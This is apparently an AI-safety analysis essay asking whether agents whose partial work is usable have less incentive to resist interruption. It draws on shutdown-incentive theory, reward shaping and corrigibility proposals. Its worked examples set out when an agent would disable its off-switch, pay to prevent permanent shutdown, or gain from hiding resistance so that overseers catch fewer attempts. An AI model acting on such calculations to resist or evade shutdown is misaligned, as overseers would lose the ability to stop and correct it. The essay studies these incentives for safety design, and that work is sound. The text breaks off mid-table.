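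Designers of agents that learn from rewards often multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Fedus and colleagues point out that a known risk of stopping at a constant rate λ has the same effect, with γ = e^(−λ). An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step therefore values future rewards as an agent with no discounting would if it expected about a 1% chance of a stop at every step.

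An agent may not know the rate, though. Fedus and colleagues reproduce a result from Peter Sozou (1998) for an agent that gives high rates exponentially less weight than low ones. Its chance of still running at time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average rate it expects. This declines more slowly than the exponential, because an agent that has lasted for a while has evidence that the rate is low. The three structures stay in the same order, with expected losses of 50%, 31% and 15% when kT is 1, compared with 63%, 37% and 16% for a known rate.

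Learning can lead an agent to expect a much lower risk of interruption than it really faces. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run. They use "death" to mean that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. An agent can never observe its own death, so its record contains only steps it survived. They prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it is following tends to zero, whatever the true risk, although it may still expect death from actions it hasn't taken. An agent that judged λ only from its own record could come to expect almost no loss from interruption, whatever its task, but one that has read about people shutting down computers has other evidence of the risk.

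### The endless task

The scanning job has a constant rate of return, but it ends. Suppose instead that an agent answers customers' questions around the clock and earns a net 10 an hour for as long as it runs. This is a very good example of an anytime task, because each answer is useful as soon as the customer has it and stays useful if the agent is later stopped.

If the agent's discount factor is 0.99 per hour, its future is worth 10 + 9.9 + 9.801 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A permanent stop takes all of this away, which is more than ten times the most the porting agent can lose. The loss is 1,000 in the first hour and still 1,000 after a year, because the agent always has an equally long future ahead of it.

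*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the same sum to model an advanced AI that people might shut down. If the chance of a shutdown is p at each step, a reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Even a 1% chance each hour cuts the expected value of the customer-service agent's future roughly in half, from 1,000 to about 503.

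These figures treat the discount factor of 0.99 as a measure of the agent's patience. If it reflected only the risk of being stopped, an agent that eliminated that risk would have no reason to discount its future, and the total of its endless stream of rewards would have no upper limit. The loss also grows without limit as more patient agents' discount factors approach 1, and at 0.999 it is 10,000.

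An agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future is an extreme case, because the reward it collects in any finite period contributes nothing to that average. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown, for most of the reward functions they might have. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it can never reach any other state, however usable its partial work is.

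Thornley gives a smaller example of an anytime task, in which an agent discovers facts and keeps the ones it has found if someone shuts it down. Thornley argues that to be at all useful, the agent should be patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. Given a few further assumptions about its preferences, it will then also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. Thornley suggests that training agents to be less patient might help, but warns that this would also make them less useful.

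Diminishing returns do remove most of the loss. Suppose the customer-service agent's earnings fall by 10% every hour, perhaps because it has answered most of the questions people are likely to ask. Its future is worth about 92 at the start, 11 after 20 hours and just over 1 after 40 hours, even though its task has no end. A fixed end has the same effect more abruptly, which is why the scanning agent has so little to lose at hour 9, just before its task is finished and its returns drop to zero.

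Premise 2 therefore depends on diminishing returns, and usability alone is not enough. Usability lets an agent secure value as it works, but the agent loses less from an interruption only if there is less left to gain. The premise holds late in a task whose returns diminish or end, if the agent cares about what the product is worth. It fails near the start of almost any worthwhile task and throughout an endless task with steady returns.

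### Stops that carry information

We have assumed so far that the agent knows what its work is worth. But people often stop a job because they know something the agent doesn't, such as that the customer has cancelled the order. If the agent cares about what people want, being stopped may then spare it wasted effort.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is unsure how much a person values the action it is about to take. If the person is rational and knows the action's value, the robot never has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because the person will use it only when the action would do harm. The robot's incentive to keep the switch weakens as the action's expected value moves further from zero. If the robot is almost sure the action is good, it has little to learn from the person's decision.

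In the ten-hour example, suppose that at hour 9 each agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its job is still wanted. If it isn't, the last hour of work would waste 4. The person holding the switch always stops an unwanted job, but also stops a wanted one by mistake 5% of the time.

For either agent, the switch saves an expected 0.4 by preventing wasted work. The porting agent would lose 96 if the person stopped it by mistake, and that risk lowers its expected value by about 4.3. For the scanning agent, the risk of a mistaken stop lowers expected value by only about 0.3. Leaving the switch in the person's hands therefore makes the scanning agent slightly better off and the porting agent worse off by almost 4. When a task has little value left to lose, an agent can benefit from leaving the switch with a supervisor who is sometimes wrong, but only if the agent is uncertain about the value of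 its work and cares about getting it right.

### Resumption and handover

The loss also depends on whether the agent resumes the task. If the porting agent is stopped at hour 9 and expects a 90% chance of resuming, its expected loss is 9.6 instead of 96, plus any loss from the delay.

If another agent takes over the job, the original agent's loss depends on what it cares about. Suppose it wants the program to work on the new operating system and doesn't mind who finishes it. A successor spends two extra hours understanding the half-finished code, then completes the job. The original agent loses 8 for those two hours, instead of 96. Even if the successor had to start from scratch and repeat nine hours of work, the loss would be 36.

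Handover helps the scanning agent much less. At hour 9, it has only 6 left to gain, which is less than the 8 a successor would lose in catching up. So nobody should take over, and the loss from interruption stays at 6. Good notes and a capable successor are worth most in completion-only tasks, where there are no usable partial results to reduce the loss.

The reduction depends on how good the successor is. If the successor has only a 50% chance of success and works for three hours either way, the porting agent expects 50 − 12 = 38 from the handover and loses 58. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, even the best form of handover left most of the unfinished problems unsolved, so an agent that knew this might not expect much from a successor.

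If an agent cares about its own reward, having a successor finish the job does not reduce its loss. Martin and colleagues prove that for a reward-maximising agent, ceasing to exist is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. The successor's rewards do not count toward the agent's total, so the porting agent loses 96 whether or not someone else finishes the job.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) offers a way to describe the cases in between. It defines an agent's effective discount factor as the share of the agent's future payoff that depends on its present identity surviving. On this view, the factor comes from how people run the agent, not from the model itself. If only a quarter of the porting agent's remaining payoff depended on its survival, it would lose about 24 if stopped at hour 9.

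The paper recommends more continuity as a way to get better work out of agents that serve someone over a long period. If the operator pays a bonus only after checking the work, an agent with no future will never receive it, so no bonus can be large enough to motivate extra effort. But continuity also gives the agent more to lose if it is replaced. An operator who wanted both hard work and easy replacement would need another source of motivation, such as the agent's concern for the result.

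If an agent cares about its own reward, its incentive to resist interruption also depends heavily on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues show that an idealised agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks it if someone subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0. In a job of fixed length, this shift would not affect the agent's choices. When a stop can end the rewards early, the shift can make the agent seek a stop it would otherwise avoid, even though the work is the same.

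*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) concludes that if shutdown gives zero reward, an agent has a reason to prevent or cause it unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. Even a small remaining value therefore gives the agent a small incentive to prevent shutdown. If the agent had to keep working for negative reward, as the diminishing-returns agent would after hour 8 if it couldn't stop by itself, it would have a reason to cause its own interruption.

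The same paper describes a simulated warehouse in which an interrupted agent loses even more than the remaining value. The agent receives 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step it takes. Its route passes through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can avoid this risk by taking a detour to press a button. The work is completion-only because the agent earns no reward unless it reaches the goal.

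But an interrupted agent has to stay where it is and keep losing 1 point per step until the episode ends, after 100 steps. If the direct route took 10 steps, for example, an agent that got through would score about 40 and an interrupted one would score −100, so pressing the button is well worth a few extra steps. If the losses ended when the agent was interrupted, it would still have a reason to press the button, but a considerably weaker one. Designers can therefore reduce the penalty for interruption in this example without changing the task or giving credit for partial work.

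### Why expected interruptions favour quick, rough results

An agent can often choose how to do a job, and the risk of interruption affects which method is best. Suppose the scanning agent could spend the first three hours writing a program that doubles its speed. It would produce nothing in those three hours and then 20 an hour for the remaining seven. Its total would be 140 instead of 100, for the same effort.

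Without interruptions, the agent should clearly write the program. With a stop rate of 0.1 per hour, writing the program still has the higher expected value, 75 against 63 for converting pages right away. At a rate of 0.3, converting pages right away has the higher expected value, 32 against 24. The two methods break even at a rate of about 0.18, or roughly a one in six chance of a stop in any hour. Above that rate, the agent does better to start converting pages right away, even though it will get less done if nobody stops it.

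The risk of interruption can also determine which jobs are worth starting. With a 20% chance of being stopped in each hour, the porting agent has about an 11% chance of finishing. Its product has an expected value of 10.7, less than its expected effort of 17.9, so it would do better not to start. The scanning agent faces the same risk but can still expect a net gain of about 18.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* works out the order in which a letter-sorting machine should run its procedures for reading a postcode, some of which are quicker and some more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the best reading it has completed. If it knows the deadline, it should run only the most accurate procedure that fits. If the deadline is random, there is always a best sequence that starts with short, rough procedures and moves on to longer, better ones.

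In a small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running only the highest-quality procedure gives an expected quality of 0.21, because the letter often arrives before it finishes. Running all three in order gives 0.25, even though the last one can never finish in time.

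The paper also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, an optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. As arrival times became less predictable, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew. The sequence does better because it has a result ready early, and it needs no extra hardware.

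Biologists have proposed that interruptions might explain impatience in animals. In laboratory experiments, pigeons and rats often choose a small amount of food soon over a larger amount later, even when waiting would yield more food in the long run. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, describe a hypothesis called discounting by interruptions, in which animals prefer the sooner food because a predator or a thieving groupmate may stop them from getting the later food. If interruptions occur at a constant rate λ, an amount A of food after a delay d is worth Ae^(−λd), the same discount as in the formula for expected loss.

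The risk of interruption probably doesn't explain why animals prefer small, early meals to large, later ones. Interruptions would probably have to be much more frequent than they are in nature, though there is little good data on natural rates. The hypothesis's formula also fails to predict a common reversal, in which an animal that prefers the small early meal switches to the large one when both are delayed by the same extra time. The hypothesis gives a sound argument for taking quick results when interruptions are frequent, but it is weak evidence that animals, or by extension AI agents, are impatient for that reason.

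An agent that did respond to the risk in this way would tend to choose work that produces usable results early, so it would lose less if it were stopped late in the job. But the final work would be of lower quality, or the agent would never attempt some projects. For example, people would get the 100 pages' worth of text instead of the 140.

The expected-loss formula also assumes that the agent's method of work is fixed. At a stop rate of 0.3, the scanning agent that gets straight to work expects 32 of a possible 100, so its loss under the formula is 68. But if the agent could remove the risk altogether, it would write the program first and produce 140, which makes preventing interruptions worth 108 to it. An agent may produce quick, usable results because it expects someone to stop it, and the profile of that work then understates what it would gain if nobody could stop it.

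## Whether the agent's own reward accrues with the work

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent's objective gives credit for partial work. That may depend on how the developers gave out reward. The translator, for example, was rewarded only for finishing the whole book. The same question arises when someone stops an agent after six sections of a ten-section report.

### Reward for the outcome alone

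In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, and training software scores each attempt and adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the outcome-based version, an automatic checker gives one score at the end of the attempt. It compares the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem, and runs a set of tests for a programming problem.

The same tests can produce very different rewards. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out two formulas. One gives a reward of 1 if the work passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the other gives the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0 under the first formula and 0.9 under the second. The first formula rewards the agent only for completing the task, even if the user would be happy with nine working features.

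All-or-nothing rewards can be hard to learn from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs the model several times on the same task and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. When a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts includes both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, this chance is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32.

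Partial credit helps because it can give failed attempts different scores. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. With all-or-nothing reward, the model never improved on its starting point, a version that had learned from examples. The team switched to counting how many of the checker's conditions the work met. Pu and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing reward and ran more attempts per task. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached the top of the public leaderboard for AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps by writing code. Pu and colleagues object that partial credit can reward progress in the wrong direction, since a program may pass nine tests using an approach that could never pass the tenth.

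Both teams chose their reward to improve performance, not to influence how an agent responds to being stopped. Cost may still push developers of long-running agents towards partial credit. A single batch of attempts in *T1* took hundreds of hours of computer time, so running four times as many would be expensive. Partial credit for long jobs would help the argument from usable partial work, because people are most likely to interrupt those jobs. But all-or-nothing reward worked well on AppWorld tasks, which take dozens of steps.

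The agent also has to receive partial credit when it is interrupted. If the checker runs only when the agent submits its work, an agent stopped after six sections gets no credit, even if the checker would have given those sections high marks.

### AnytimeReasoner

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AnytimeReasoner, a training method that does score unfinished work. It applies to language models that reason at length before answering, like the ones Wu and colleagues interrupted.

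The model first reasons about a mathematics problem until it finishes or reaches 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The software then cuts copies of the reasoning at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. From each copy, and from the full version, the model writes short answers of at most 128 tokens, and a checker marks them right or wrong. The objective is a weighted sum of the marks:

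J_anytime = average over problems and attempts of [P₁r(2,000) + P₂r(4,000) + P₃r(6,000) + P₄r(8,000)]

Here r(b) is the average mark for answers based on the first b tokens. Each weight is the assumed probability that the reasoning will have to stop at that budget, and the weights add up to 1. Qi and colleagues call this set of probabilities the prior. They tried equal weights, weights proportional to the budget (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), and putting all the weight on 8,000 tokens, which is ordinary outcome reward.

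With equal weights, an attempt that reaches the right answer by 4,000 tokens and keeps it earns 0.75, while one that reaches it only at 8,000 earns 0.25. Ordinary outcome reward would give both 1. Rewarding correct answers at every budget therefore favours early answers, and in one of the paper's comparisons it also led the model to reason more briefly than GRPO did.

The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40,315 training problems, with eight full attempts at each. Qi and colleagues then tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

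| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.6 | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| GRPO | 50.7 | 43.0 | 7.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, all weight on 8,000 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 7.8 |
| AnytimeReasoner, weights proportional to budget | 52.6 | 45.6 | 7.0 |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5 | 46.0 | 6.5 |

The last column is roughly the accuracy lost by stopping early. GRPO raised accuracy at every length, but most at full length, so it increased this loss. Equal weights reduced the loss from 7.7 points to 6.5 and also gave a higher full-length score than GRPO.

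Most of the improvement in interrupted answers came from changes other than rewarding partial reasoning. AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO by 1.9 points on average across the budgets even when reasoning earned reward only at full length. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training the model separately to write answers from unfinished reasoning, and to a less noisy way of judging which reasoning did better than expected. Weighting all budgets equally, so that partial reasoning also earned reward, added another 1.1 points. This effect was modest and measured in a small model, but the change barely reduced performance at full length.

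Qi and colleagues also prove an inequality. Write J for the average score when the model always gets its full budget. For a model that extracts the best available answer from any unfinished reasoning,

J_anytime ≤ J ≤ J_anytime / P₄

The left-hand part holds because extra reasoning can't hurt such a model. On the right, P₄ is the weight on the full budget. With equal weights, the full-length score is therefore between one and four times the anytime score. The two scores are equal if the model always has its answer by 2,000 tokens, and the full-length score is four times the anytime score if the model never has its answer before 8,000.

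They use the inequality to argue that improving the anytime score should also improve the full-length score. The inequality also matters for interruption, because J − J_anytime is what the model would gain by ensuring that it always got its full budget. Suppose its chances of a right answer at the four budgets are 20%, 40%, 50% and 60%. With equal weights, its expected score is 0.425. If it always got all 8,000 tokens, the score would be 0.6. An agent with this objective would still do better by lengthening its budget if it could, unless the extra reasoning added nothing.

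AnytimeReasoner's training never lets the model choose whether to accept or resist being stopped. The model finishes its reasoning before the software cuts copies of it short, so it receives no stop request and has no way to prevent or delay one. The training therefore gives the same reward to a model that would disable its off-switch if it could and to one that would leave the switch alone. AnytimeReasoner improves the partial work available from a stopped model, but it doesn't teach the model to accept interruption or test whether it does.

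### Progress rewards, and taking them back

Developers can also reward an agent for progress at each step, but doing this carelessly can produce odd results. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

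The paper that Klassen's slides explain, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives a remedy. (Russell is the author of the coffee argument.) The developers assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which measures how far along the agent is. For moving from situation s to situation s′, the agent receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and riding towards the goal earns 3, riding back costs 3, and a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which behaviour is best. Any other way of paying for moves between situations can change it, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

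For the report agent, let the potential be 10 for each finished section and ignore discounting. After six sections, it has received 60 in progress rewards. Whether it still has the 60 after a stop depends on one more number, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found by adding up the extra rewards over a whole attempt. The potentials in the middle cancel, leaving

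total with progress rewards = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting situation and s_N is the one in which the attempt ends, after N steps. The report agent starts at zero, so everything depends on the potential at the end. If the developers leave it at 60, the agent keeps 60. If they set it to zero, the last step brings a reward of −60, and the agent has nothing. The task is completion-only again.

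Grześ recommends setting the potential at the end of a task to zero, because otherwise an agent can favor an ending with a high potential over one with a high reward. In his example, one ending earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent that keeps its progress rewards will choose the second ending unless it discounts the future very heavily. An agent writing a report could similarly learn to stop at a draft that only looks impressive.

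The rule applies wherever an attempt ends, including at a limit on the number of steps, so a developer who follows it also takes back the progress rewards from interrupted attempts. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that under this rule, every attempt that ends without reaching the goal gets the same total reward if the task gives reward only at the goal. Its method keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee about best behaviour in exchange for faster learning.

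Progress rewards that satisfy the theorem's condition can speed up learning, but they cannot weaken the agent's incentive to resist shutdown. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that potential-based rewards lower the value of every action available in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s). If disabling the off-switch was the agent's best action before the developers added progress rewards, it is therefore still the best action afterwards. To weaken the incentive, developers have to break the theorem's condition and let the agent keep its progress rewards when someone stops it.

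Even that may not be enough. Suppose the finished report earns 100 for passing its test. Ignoring effort, an agent stopped after six sections would lose the following amounts:

| Reward scheme | Stopped after six sections | Finished | Loss from the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test plus progress, progress taken back | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test plus progress, progress kept | 60 | 200 | 140 |
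| Progress only, progress kept | 60 | 100 | 40 |

If developers add progress rewards to the reward for passing the test, and let the agent keep the ones it has earned, the agent loses more when it is interrupted, because it also misses the rewards for the four unwritten sections. It loses less only if progress rewards replace the test reward, but then the developers no longer reward what they most want, a report that works as a whole.

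In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of reward for agents that fix software problems. Their potential gives a weight of 0.05 to finding the relevant files and 0.2 to passing the tests that the original code failed, with deductions for breaking anything that used to work. Success at the end counts for 1. To measure progress, they repeat each change on a separate copy of the files and run the tests there while the agent carries on. Their formulas contain no step that takes the progress rewards back at the end.

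The trained agent solved 63.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, compared with 58.2% for GRPO and 59.4% for the same method without progress rewards. But most of the agent's reward still depends on finishing the task. An agent that has found every relevant file and fixed half the tests has earned only 0.15 for progress and still has 1.1 to gain. These figures are a rough guide, because the method uses progress rewards to adjust individual steps and does not add them into one total. Cui and colleagues also found that performance improved and then declined as they increased the weights on progress, so weights large enough to matter for interruption could make the agent worse at its job.

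### Time limits in training

Developers usually cap the length of each training attempt. The software can treat the cap as the end of the task or only as the point where the data stops, and this choice can greatly change how much reward an agent expects from continuing.

Many training methods have the agent learn to estimate the reward still to come from each situation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains what happens to this estimate when the agent reaches a time limit. If the limit ends the task, the software records that no further reward follows. If the limit only interrupts the task, the software uses the agent's own estimate in place of the reward that would have followed, a step called bootstrapping.

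Suppose the customer-service agent, which earns a net 10 an hour with a discount factor of 0.99, trains in eight-hour shifts and always knows how much time is left. If the end of the shift is a true ending, its future reward is worth about 77 at the start of the shift and 10 at the start of the last hour. If the end of the shift is only a cut, its future reward is worth 1,000 at every moment. A permanent stop one hour before the end of the shift would therefore lose the agent 100 times as much in the second case, even though the work, rewards and shift length are the same.

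Pardo and colleagues found differences of this kind in practice. In a small grid world, an agent could earn 50 by reaching one corner or 20 by reaching another. It lost 1 for each move, and each attempt lasted at most three steps. When the limit counted as an ending and the agent could see the time remaining, it learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. When the limit counted only as an interruption, the agent learned to head for the corner worth 50, however far away it was.

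They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. When training treated the time limit as an interruption, attempts of only 200 steps were enough for the robot to learn to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When training treated the limit as a true ending and the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain extra distance, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

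True endings give an agent something like Drexler's bounded goals, but it still has a reason to avoid being stopped early. Two hours into its shift, the customer-service agent would lose about 59 in reward if it were stopped. The hopping robot's dive also suggests a drawback, since an agent with no stake in what happens after the limit has no reason to leave things in good order.

GRPO has no learned estimate of future reward to substitute for a missing ending, so developers of language models have handled cut-off attempts in other ways. One is to treat them as failures. *DAPO* (2025) describes penalizing over-long answers as the default and notes that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. In its experiments, leaving those answers out of the training updates made training steadier and improved results. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), however, counting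 cut-off answers as failures made the model use tokens more efficiently and did not prevent it from improving later under a higher length limit.

Leaving out cut-off attempts can also stop a model from learning. This happened in a case described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where so many good attempts reached the limit that excluding them discarded most of the data. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, does not train the model directly on cut-off attempts. It still includes their scores in the group average, so they affect how good the finished attempts look by comparison.

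If cut-off attempts count as failures, the model could learn to finish within the limit, but a usable draft earns no more reward than an empty page. If the software discards them, the model learns only from attempts that ran to the end, much as Martin and colleagues' idealised agent learns only from the steps it survives. Discarding them avoids teaching the model that being stopped is bad, but it doesn't teach the model that unfinished work has value. Of the methods described here for training language models, only AnytimeReasoner deliberately cuts work short and then rewards what the model has produced so far.

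### The training reward and the agent's goal

All of this assumes that the agent's objective is the reward the developers used. The agent may have a different objective, because training only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and several goals can lead to the same high scores.

Suppose developers reward the report agent for each good section and never interrupt it. It might come to act as if it wanted good sections, or a finished report, or whatever the user has asked for. All three goals produce the same ten sections in training, but they differ in what the agent loses if someone stops it after six. If it wants good sections, it loses four. If it wants a finished report, it loses everything it was working for. If it wants to do what the user asks, it may lose nothing when the user is the one who asked it to stop.

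All-or-nothing rewards also leave the agent's goal uncertain. An agent rewarded only for finished reports could still have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. Rewarding only finished work makes it more plausible that the agent values only completion, and rewarding partial work makes it more plausible that the agent values incremental progress, but neither proves that it does.

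Some of Pardo and colleagues' agents learned behaviour that their reward did not favour. In the grid world, an agent that was not told how much time remained set off for goals it had no time to reach, losing 1 point for every wasted step. A version of the hopping robot that also lacked this information, and did not discount future rewards, learned to stay in one place and collect a small bonus for remaining upright, although the developers had wanted it to move forward.

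For language models, the amounts of reward are even weaker evidence of what the agent has at stake. GRPO uses only the differences between scores in a group, so scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 lead to the same adjustments as −1, −1, −1 and 0, though a shift like that could make Martin and colleagues' idealised agent seek death instead of avoiding it. A language model also begins reinforcement learning with tendencies from its earlier training, and some methods are designed to preserve them. Pu and colleagues, for example, penalise their model for moving too far from the original version.

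Developers could test how an agent values partial work by offering the report agent a choice between keeping its six finished sections and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of a complete ten-section report and a 50% chance of losing everything. An agent that values each section equally should keep the six, since the gamble is worth only five on average, while an agent that values only the complete report should gamble. Because the test does not involve shutdown, it could reveal how the agent values partial work separately from anything it had learned to do when people try to stop it. The agent might still choose differently in a real job, especially if it could tell that the offer was a test.

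## Whether a smaller loss is enough to stop an agent resisting

Premise 3 is that an agent that loses little from an interruption has little reason to resist it. But a small reason can be enough if resisting has little downside or is likely to work.

### The resistance threshold

An agent that maximises expected value resists an interruption when

p × L > C

The agent resists when the remaining value, L, is more than C/p, where C is the value the agent gives up by resisting and p is the chance that resisting works.

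Suppose resisting has a 0.5 chance of success and lowers the agent's payoff by 20 either way. The agent then does better to resist only when the remaining value of its job is above 40. In the ten-hour example, the remaining value of the porting job starts at 60 and rises by 4 an hour, so the porting agent resists whenever the stop comes. The remaining value of the scanning job also starts at 60 but falls by 6 an hour, so after about 3.3 hours it drops below 40 and the scanning agent does better to accept a stop.

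Other chances and costs give different answers:

| Chance of success | Cost | Threshold | Porting agent resists | Scanning agent resists | Agent with diminishing returns resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | Always | Until hour 3.3 | Until hour 1.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Always | Until hour 6.7 | Until hour 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Always | Until hour 8.3 | Until hour 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | From hour 5 | Never | Never |
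| 0.2 | 20 | 100 | Never | Never | Never |
| Any above 0 | 0 | 0 | Always | Until it finishes | Until it finishes |

If resisting has no downside for the agent, any loss from being stopped is enough to make it resist, so usable partial work makes no difference until the job is done. If resisting has a large downside, the porting agent may accept a stop in the first half of the job but resist one in the second half, after it has put in most of the effort.

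Much of what deters an agent from resisting may be the risk of getting caught. If the penalty is 100 and people notice one attempt in five, the expected penalty is 20. If the agent gets better at hiding what it does and people notice only one attempt in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 5, and the scanning agent resists for 8.3 hours instead of 3.3. If the scanned text were worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the same effort and the original expected penalty of 20, the agent would resist for all but the last 25 minutes. So the task can give people a margin of safety, but a more capable agent or a more valuable job can remove it.

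### Resisting in advance

An agent can also try to prevent a stop before it has finished any usable work. What it gains by doing so depends on when it expects the stop, not on when it acts. Suppose each agent learns at the start of the job that someone will stop it at hour 9. The scanning agent would lose only 6, so it has little reason to interfere, even though it hasn't scanned any pages yet. If the agents instead expect the stop in the first few minutes, each would lose about 60, so both give up 20 to resist.

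The expected loss can be much smaller when the time of a stop is uncertain. At the earlier rate of 0.1 stops per job, it was 7.6 for the porting agent and 2.9 for the scanning agent. If one act at the start were certain to prevent any stop, both agents would give up 2 to do it, only the porting agent would give up 5, and neither would give up 20.

But disabling an off-switch once may protect many jobs. If the agent's objective covers a series of ten-hour jobs, the porting agent gains by giving up 20 to disable the switch when at least three jobs are still to come, and the scanning agent gains when at least seven are. The customer-service agent, whose endless future is worth 1,000, would give up as much as 500 for a 0.5 chance of preventing a permanent shutdown.

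Making the loss smaller therefore helps only while resisting has a large enough downside for the agent. Several researchers have instead tried to design agents with no incentive to resist, whatever their task.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

One way is to compensate the agent, but only within its objective. If someone stops the porting agent at hour 9, its objective credits it with 96, which is what it would have gained by finishing. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, known as utility indifference, in 2010. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) describe it as a correcting term that keeps the expected value of shutdown equal to that of staying on.

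The payment has to match the loss, which is easier when the loss is small. If the developers pay 10% too little at hour 9, the porting agent is 9.6 short and the scanning agent only 0.6. With a 0.5 chance of success, the porting agent would then resist if it could do so for less than 4.8, and the scanning agent if it could do so for less than 0.3. If the developers pay 10% too much, the porting agent would gain 9.6 from being stopped and the scanning agent 0.6, which gives each a reason to provoke a stop. Usable partial work therefore makes errors in compensation matter less late in a job, but not at the start, when both payments should be 60 and a 10% error is 6 for either agent.

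Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a problem that arises even if the compensation is exact. If the compensation equals what the agent would expect to gain once it has reached a point where someone could shut it down, the agent has no reason to resist at that point. But it might have a reason to avoid getting there, and a tiny side effect then determines whether anyone can stop it. The agent will avoid the point if doing so brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because it can reuse the computing resources of the shutdown mechanism, but not if doing so leaves it slightly worse off.

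The developers could try to adjust the payment so that the agent is also exactly indifferent to avoiding that point. But an indifferent agent has no reason to choose either option, so its behaviour is undefined. It could let a person break the tie, but Carey points out that ties would arise whenever the agent could affect its chance of being shut down. It would have to defer to people so often that there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

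Compensation also removes an agent's reason to have usable work ready when someone stops it. A compensated agent behaves as if nobody could shut it down, so it has no reason to keep its off-switch working either. When stops are frequent, an ordinary scanning agent skips the three-hour program that would raise its output from 100 to 140. A compensated agent writes the program however likely a stop is. If it is stopped early, the compensation makes up for the missing pages in the agent's own accounting, but the user still doesn't get them.

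### The corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) proposes rewarding the agent earlier. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes or shutdowns that people request through designated channels. The method turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in three steps.

First, the agent gets the ability to refuse any stop request for free. This sounds like the opposite of what the developers want, but it makes disabling the off-switch a waste of effort. Second, the agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before anything happens. The reward is the value it predicts for that action if it were to refuse all stop requests, and it gets this amount whether or not it does refuse. The agent cares only about the reward for its current choice, so a later stop cannot take anything away. Third, it gets a small bonus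 δ for choosing to accept stop requests:

reward = predicted value of the action with refusal + δ if the agent accepts

Suppose the porting agent at hour 9 can disable its off-switch at a cost of 20, and δ is 1:

| Action | Refuse stop requests | Accept stop requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 96 | 97 |
| Disable the switch, then keep working | 76 | 77 |

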